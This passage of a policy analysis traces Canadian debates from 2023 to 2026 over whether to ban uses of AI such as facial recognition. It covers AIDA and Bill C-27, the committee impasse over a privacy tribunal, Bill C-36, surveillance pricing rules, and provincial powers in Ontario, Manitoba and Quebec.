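The clearest objection to bans in general came from outside the Canadian debate. In comments on the EU's draft law, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) called banning a technology "an extreme remedy". It asked legislators to name the specific uses they objected to and consider how serious the harm was. It believed that a broad ban on biometric identification by private entities, which some in the European Parliament wanted, would have blocked many beneficial uses.

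That criticism is fair against the broadest Canadian requests, such as Brandusescu's, which taken literally would have banned even using the technology to search for a kidnapped child. It is much weaker against a ban drafted the way the Chamber recommends. Class 3 already separated authentication with consent from other identification, so a drafter could have started from the government's own text to ban only identification in public without consent.

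ITIF also objected to the Canadian government's evidence. In the companion document, the government had cited an analysis of "facial recognition systems" that showed bias against women and people of colour. ITIF replied that the 2018 study had tested facial *analysis*, in this case whether commercial software could tell a person's gender from a photograph. Facial recognition matches one face with another, and ITIF said that in recent American government tests the best algorithms had shown "undetectable" differences between demographic groups. This claim is hard to reconcile with Israel's testimony about false matches, and even if ITIF is right, it does not answer McPhail's worry about accurate software.

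ITIF's correction also exposes a flaw in the amendments that ITIF did not mention. The government used a study of gender-guessing software to show why Canada needed AIDA, then drafted a biometric class that did not cover guessing gender.

### Existing law

ITIF mainly recommended strengthening Canada's existing laws. The Canadian Human Rights Act forbids discrimination whether or not a computer is involved, and PIPEDA protects personal information. For deepfake pornography, ITIF proposed extending the criminal law on distributing intimate images without consent. It also thought that companies often correct themselves. Amazon, for example, tested a hiring tool, found that it penalised women and abandoned the project in 2017 without using it to evaluate applicants.

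The argument has some force in this case, because privacy regulators had condemned Clearview without any AI law. But Champagne himself called the existing privacy framework "completely outdated". On 17 October his senior official, Mark Schaan, told INDU that PIPEDA gave the Privacy Commissioner no power to issue orders or to suspend the use of personal information while it was causing harm. It did not provide for meaningful penalties either. The Government of Canada had also pointed out in March that people who suffer discrimination by an AI system may never find out, and so will not complain to a human rights commission.

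The argument that existing law made a ban unnecessary therefore depended on Parliament also passing the CPPA, which would have let the commissioner issue orders. Critics doubted that even this would be enough. Perkins objected, as Konikoff and colleagues had, that the CPPA let companies use data without consent for their own "legitimate interests". Champagne answered that the exception was very limited and that the commissioner would supervise it. He gave the example of a shop passing a customer's address to a delivery service. That use is harmless, but the example does not show whether face recognition at a mall entrance would qualify.

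The Amazon case does not apply well to surveillance. Amazon had a commercial reason to drop a tool that chose the wrong candidates, but a company that sells face searches to the police has no such reason to abandon a product that works.

### Federal power and the police

AIDA's main duties relied on Parliament's power over international and interprovincial trade, while the provinces control most local business and local policing. A witness told INDU on 28 November that any AI law must respect "the constitutional division of powers", and that AIDA either failed this and several other tests or had unknowable effects (House of Commons, 2023). Under this division, another witness said, Parliament could use Bill C-27 to regulate companies that sell facial recognition systems to the police, "but not their use by the police" (openparliament.ca).

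The minister agreed that the bill did not cover government institutions and defended leaving them out. In his November guide, he wrote that they work in a different legal setting, because the Charter binds them and the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making already governs federal use of AI. AIDA would still have applied to a private firm that sold a high-impact system to police, courts or health authorities.

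The Charter binds the police, but it usually protects people only after someone challenges a search in court, and people who do not know that a camera has scanned them cannot bring a challenge. The directive is a government policy, which ministers can change without a vote in Parliament. In October 2024 a member of Parliament complained, in remarks on openparliament.ca, that the government had not carried out any of ETHI's recommendations on facial recognition in two years and would offer Bill C-27 as its response. The bill could not have been an adequate response to the police half of ETHI's recommended moratorium, because it did not regulate police use.

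Parliament could still have banned AI uses not covered by its trade power by making them criminal offences, since AIDA's criminal offences did not depend on trade. But prosecutors would then have had to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, which would have made the ban harder to enforce than a regulatory one.

### Three cases

The effect of copying Article 5 into AIDA depends heavily on who uses the system. The table compares three uses under the original bill, the November 2023 amendments, and the amended bill with the EU's eight bans of 2024 added word for word. "Allowed" means that AIDA itself would not have forbidden the use, though privacy law might have.

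| Use | AIDA as tabled | AIDA as amended | Amended AIDA with Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm scrapes faces from the web and sells searches | Allowed, with duties if regulations made it high-impact | Allowed, with class 3 duties | Banned |
| A mall estimates shoppers' age and sex | Allowed, with duties if regulations made it high-impact | Allowed, probably with no high-impact duties | Allowed, probably with no high-impact duties |
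| Police scan a street live | Police not covered; seller has duties if regulations made the system high-impact | Police not covered; seller has duties under classes 3 and 7 | Police still not covered; a private contractor might be |

Copying Article 5 would have made the biggest difference to the scraping firm, because Article 5 bans untargeted scraping itself. Under the amended bill, the firm's duties would have begun only when it put its system on the market, so it could have collected billions of faces first. Cabinet could have made regulations about the data companies use to develop AI, and these might have restricted scraped photographs, but none had been written. Such regulations also might not have covered the collection of photographs that a firm like Clearview needs to search. The firm is a private company in international trade, so the ban would have fitted AIDA's scope without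 further changes.

Copying Article 5 would have changed nothing for the mall, because none of its bans covers what Cadillac Fairview did. The November amendments might have left the mall with fewer duties than the original bill. In March 2023 ISED was considering systems that predict personal characteristics as possible high-impact systems, and the regulations could have included them. After November the mall would have had high-impact duties only if it used its estimates for a purpose in another class, such as deciding what to charge a customer for a service, or if cabinet had added a new class.

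The police case fails for a different reason. The EU's ban applies directly to what the officers are doing, but AIDA exempted the RCMP, and a city force scanning a street is hardly engaged in interprovincial trade. Since AIDA did cover sellers, a drafter could have tried banning the sale of live identification systems to police, but this would have missed any system that a force built for itself. It would also have been cruder than the European rule, which lets a court or independent authority approve a search for a particular missing child or suspect. A seller cannot know whom the police will look for, so a ban on sales must either block the permitted searches too or let the police buy the system and rely on another law to control its use. Israel's proposal to put limits on police use in the Criminal Code avoided this difficulty, because the Code applies to officers of every force, whoever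 made their software.

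## The end of the bill and what followed, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 INDU moved from hearing witnesses to clause-by-clause study of Bill C-27, the stage at which a committee debates and votes on amendments. In a speech recorded in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #352 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*, Conservative member Bernard Généreux put the number of amendments at roughly 250, including 55 from the government. The committee started with the CPPA and never reached AIDA, which came last in the bill. It therefore never debated or voted on adding banned uses to AIDA, and any such amendments among the 250 lapsed.

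### Stuck on the tribunal

On 19 September 2024, members were still on clause 2, which contained the CPPA (openparliament.ca). A week later, the Liberal member Ryan Turnbull said they had "reached an impasse" over the proposed privacy tribunal (transcript, openparliament.ca).

The Conservatives, the Bloc Québécois and the New Democratic Party (NDP) all opposed the tribunal. Généreux thought that existing bodies such as the Privacy Commissioner could do its work without the extra cost. Brian Masse of the NDP pointed to the Competition Bureau, which already had a tribunal above it. He complained that Rogers had been able to pursue the bureau for $5 million after it tried to stop the company from taking over Shaw, a rival telecoms company. He also accused the Liberals of filibustering their own bill. Turnbull rejected that description and said that members of every party had been asking officials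 for clarification.

According to House of Commons minutes, the committee planned to return to the bill on 21 October 2024 and work on nothing else until it had finished, but this did not happen. Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments* records that on 21 November the committee confirmed the study would stay paused until at least February 2025, with the parties still divided over the tribunal and AIDA. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and the bill.

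### The debate of 9 October 2024

While the committee was stuck, the House spent two hours on ETHI's 2022 report on facial recognition. Matthew Green of the NDP, who had worked on the report, repeated its call for a moratorium but described it as stricter than it was. In his version, police and companies would have needed both consultation with the Privacy Commissioner and a judge's authorisation, but ETHI had asked for one or the other. Masse also wanted to halt facial recognition "until we get some controls".

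The Conservatives attacked the government for doing nothing, but they did not ask for a list of bans either. Michelle Rempel Garner said that Bill C-27 contained "absolutely nothing on facial recognition", and Généreux said much the same. This was true of the bill as tabled, but neither mentioned that the minister's amendments of November 2023 would have made most biometric identification high-impact. Rempel Garner also told the House that nothing stopped a shopping centre from capturing its visitors' biometric data. The Privacy Commissioner had found in 2020 that Cadillac Fairview broke the existing law by doing so, although he could not fine the company.

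Généreux came closest to endorsing European-style bans, perhaps unintentionally, when he suggested splitting the bill and dealing with AI first, "in line with what just passed in Europe". That would presumably have included the bans in Article 5. Kevin Lamoureux, speaking for the government, asked Green which of the report's recommendations the minister's written response had failed to address. Green named changes to human rights law and penalties for breaking privacy law, but not the moratorium he had called for minutes earlier.

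### Why the bill failed

In *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, Attard-Frost (2025) blames the bill's death on its closed consultation, vague requirements and lack of an independent regulator, and on a government too weak to fix these defects. The government held more than 300 meetings on AIDA, all after it had tabled the bill. Of these, 216 were with businesses and nine with civil society.

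These defects explain why AIDA had so few defenders, but not why the committee got stuck in the privacy half of the bill. Opposition members blamed the government for putting privacy and AI in one bill and then refusing to separate them. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), a law firm's bulletin on the privacy bill that came next, also says that combining privacy and AI slowed progress. Splitting the bill would have let the committee take up AIDA without first settling the argument about the tribunal.

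Delay also contributed to the bill's failure. The bill took ten months to reach committee, and another five passed before the first witness appeared. Généreux accused the government of letting other legislation go ahead of it. If the bill had reached committee in 2022, it might have survived a long argument about the tribunal. Most likely, the dispute over the tribunal stalled the bill until prorogation ended it, and AIDA's unpopularity gave the opposition little reason to compromise.

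The dispute over bans seems to have played almost no part in the bill's end. None of these accounts mentions it, and no party appears to have made a list of banned uses a condition of its support. At most, the dispute had an indirect effect, because several groups that wanted bans also wanted AIDA withdrawn.

### An international promise to consider bans

On 11 February 2025, five weeks after the prorogation, Canada signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can join its treaties. Article 16 of the convention requires each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or a ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

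This duty requires governments only to consider bans, and each government decides for itself which uses are incompatible. Canada would be bound only after ratifying the convention. But the convention does cover public authorities, including the police, whom AIDA had left out. Its coverage of private companies is looser, since a state may either apply the convention's obligations to them or take other measures. It excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to their national security activities. A Canadian government could cite Article 16 in support of banning live face recognition by police, but it could also assess the question and decide against a ban.

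### Solomon's approach and the 2026 strategy

Attard-Frost expected the Conservatives to win the next election and replace AIDA's broad framework with a few laws for specific high-risk uses. The Liberals, led by Mark Carney, won in April 2025 instead, but took roughly the approach Attard-Frost had expected from the Conservatives. In June 2025, Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for artificial intelligence, said the country had overemphasized warnings and regulation and should focus more on the economic benefits.

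That autumn he ran a 30-day public consultation on a new AI strategy, which appeared on 4 June 2026. The strategy mentioned the need to modernise privacy law, but Fasken describes a "conspicuous silence on AI legislation". The government put the rules it did want into two bills. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, covers chatbots among other things, and Bill C-36 covers personal information and automated decisions.

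The government was willing to use prohibitions. One of the June measures would require social media platforms to ban children under 16, according to Karadeglija's (2026) report for The Canadian Press, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*. But the government did not propose a general AI law to which anyone could attach a list of banned uses.

### What Bill C-36 forbids

Solomon introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. It would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, which keeps most of the old CPPA, including many of the changes INDU had voted for before its work stalled. The bill has no counterpart to Article 5. Its clearest outright prohibition is on re-identifying people, with or without AI, from data that a company has stripped of direct identifiers. According to the Department of Justice's *Bill C-36* (2026), the prohibition has exceptions for purposes such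 as security testing, and breaking it would be an offence punishable by a fine.

Biometric information that can uniquely identify a person would count as "sensitive". Rempel Garner had complained in 2024 that Bill C-27 lacked such a rule. The label would not ban anything, but it would require the regulator to take the collection of facial data more seriously. A company would still have to pass the CPPA's appropriate-purpose test, which applies even when people consent.

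The test could work against a firm like Clearview, which had already failed the equivalent test in existing law. Under Bill C-36, unlike existing law, the regulator could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. These powers would fix much of the weakness that the Clearview case exposed, without any new ban. But the bill also loosens the consent rules for training AI on publicly accessible information, and a company that scrapes photographs would surely argue that the looser rules cover it. The EU's ban on scraping faces leaves much less room for such an argument.

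A mall that identifies its visitors by face could more easily argue that it doesn't need their consent. The bill lets companies collect information without consent for certain "business activities", including security, if a reasonable person would expect it and the company is not trying to influence anyone's behaviour. It also brings back the CPPA's exception for "legitimate interests", but a company must first carry out a privacy impact assessment and mitigate the harm it can foresee. Cameras that watch for known shoplifters might qualify for one of these exceptions. Cameras that recognise shoppers in order to sell them things probably don't qualify as a business activity, so the mall would have to rely on the legitimate interests exception.

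Bill C-36 improves on the amended AIDA for software that guesses age and sex, which AIDA would probably not have subjected to the duties for high-impact systems. The bill defines personal information to include whatever a company infers about an identifiable person, so a guess about a shopper's age could fall under the privacy rules if the company could link it to that shopper.

The bill does not cover the police, and neither did AIDA. It keeps the existing rules that let companies give personal information to government institutions without consent in certain cases, such as when an agency with lawful authority suspects that the information relates to national security. CCLA's *Proposed Bill C-36 Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* objects that the bill does nothing to make police reliance on private companies' data more transparent. Tamir Israel, who now runs the association's privacy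 programme, said that the bill "offers scant constraints on AI". His statement criticised the bill's exceptions to consent but did not renew his 2022 request for a moratorium on police use of face recognition.

The choice of regulator may matter as much as the rules. A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would take over private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner, who answers to Parliament. Cabinet would appoint the commission's members, and the commission would report through a minister. It would have to weigh economic growth, innovation and Canada's trade obligations. Critics of AIDA had wanted a regulator more independent than an ISED official, but on privacy the new commission would be less independent than the current regulator.

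Parliament's official record, *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), shows no second-reading debate before the summer break. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bill was still waiting for that debate when the House was about to return on 21 September. Bill C-36 also depends on Bill C-34, which would create the commission.

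### Surveillance pricing

In 2026, politicians proposed banning surveillance pricing more often than any other use of personal data. In surveillance pricing, a retailer uses what it knows about a customer to set that customer's price, so two shoppers may see different prices for the same item at the same moment. Effoduh (2026) reports in *Your browsing history could soon set your grocery bill* that on 15 April the House of Commons voted down a motion to ban the practice. The NDP had called for such a ban in the House that day.

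Two months later the government presented Bill C-36 as a way to prevent "inappropriate uses such as surveillance pricing", in the words of Hicks Morley's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026). But the bill does not mention the practice, according to The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data*. Solomon wants to stop personalised prices when the harms outweigh the benefits, without interfering with loyalty programmes or promotional discounts. He plans to leave the details to guidance from the new commission. He told reporters that the government had to be "super careful", and the rules are unlikely to take effect before 2028 (The Canadian Press' *Canada’s new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026)).

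So the government took the same approach to pricing that AIDA had taken to AI in general, setting a standard for someone else to define later. The CCLA argues that even this standard is not new, because existing privacy law already forbids inappropriate uses of data. If that is right, the bill adds only penalties, which are useful but leave unclear which prices are illegal for a retailer to charge.

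Manitoba did write a rule, Bill 49, which its government announced in March 2026 and which was law by 1 June. According to the explanatory note to the Government of Manitoba's *The Business Practices Amendment Act* (2026), the rule covers using algorithms and large-scale data collection to *increase* the price of a good for a specific consumer. The word "increase" addresses Solomon's worry about discounts, though a shop could presumably still raise the list price and give most customers a discount. The practice is lawful if the consumer consents, according to Torys' *Manitoba introduces algorithmic pricing and public sector AI regulation* (2026), so the rule's effect will depend heavily on whether ticking a box when joining a loyalty scheme counts as consent.

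Solomon's caution is partly reasonable, since a careless ban could outlaw student discounts. But Manitoba's example shows that a legislature can separate the practice it dislikes from the one it wants to keep in under three months.

### Who still asks for a list

Solomon's consultation annoyed many civil-society groups, and in January 2026 more than 160 of them set up their own, the People's Consultation on AI. *People’s Consultation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a submission to it from the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), contains the most complete Canadian list of proposed bans so far. ICLMG, a coalition of 45 organisations that had also backed the 2024 proposals to INDU, asked for ten uses to be banned. Eight come from the original Article 5. The other two cover decisions about people's lives, such as immigration status, social benefits and health, and decisions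 about deploying or controlling autonomous weapons.

The group learned from some of the arguments about AIDA. It wants the law to cover government, including the police and intelligence agencies, which would give the ban on live identification practical effect. It also wants cabinet to be able to add uses to the list by regulation, which would address the objection that a list goes out of date.

The wording is less careful. ICLMG removed much of the EU's language on exceptions, which it regards as loopholes. The ban on emotion recognition at work could cover a system that warns a pilot's employer of distress in the cockpit, because the exception for safety is gone. Police could not use live identification to find a kidnapped child, because their exceptions are gone too. Supporters of the list may accept both drawbacks. The group also kept the words "for law enforcement" in the ban on live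 identification, so the ban would still not cover malls.

The ban on decisions about people's lives goes much further than anything in Article 5. Read literally, it would stop software from approving or refusing even a simple benefits claim. It is also unclear whether an official who signs off on a computer's recommendation has made the decision. Bill C-36 would set a milder rule for companies. Someone subject to an automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects could ask for an explanation and put their case in writing to an employee able to review the decision.

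CIPPIC asked for less in a brief to INDU, which was studying AI again in 2026, this time its opportunities, risks and regulation in strategic industries. CIPPIC's *Toward a Framework for Rights-Based AI Regulation in Canada* (2026), its summary of that brief, recommends a federal AI law on the EU's model and rules for government use, including policing. It suggests that Canada consider "complying with" the EU act's provisions, which would implicitly include Article 5, but it names no use to ban. A government could adopt the EU's risk categories without the top one, as AIDA had come close to doing, and still say that it had followed most of this advice.

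### Powers in the provinces

Ontario's Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, passed in November 2024, lets the provincial cabinet make regulations prohibiting uses of AI by public bodies. The act itself lists no prohibited uses, so it is closer to Brandusescu and Sieber's proposal for a reserve power to ban than to Article 5. Manitoba's Bill 51, which became law on the same day as the province's pricing rule, also allows regulations on AI in the public sector.

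Quebec's power is older, and the province has used it to stop a project. A provincial statute on information technology requires express consent before an organisation uses biometrics to verify or confirm someone's identity, and it lets the province's privacy regulator prohibit a biometric database. In February 2025 the regulator barred Metro, a supermarket chain, from launching a system that would have compared customers' faces with those of suspected shoplifters, unless the customers expressly consented. Shoplifters are unlikely to consent, so the rule had the effect of a ban. The rule resembles the consent requirement that Israel had asked Parliament in 2022 to put in federal privacy law.
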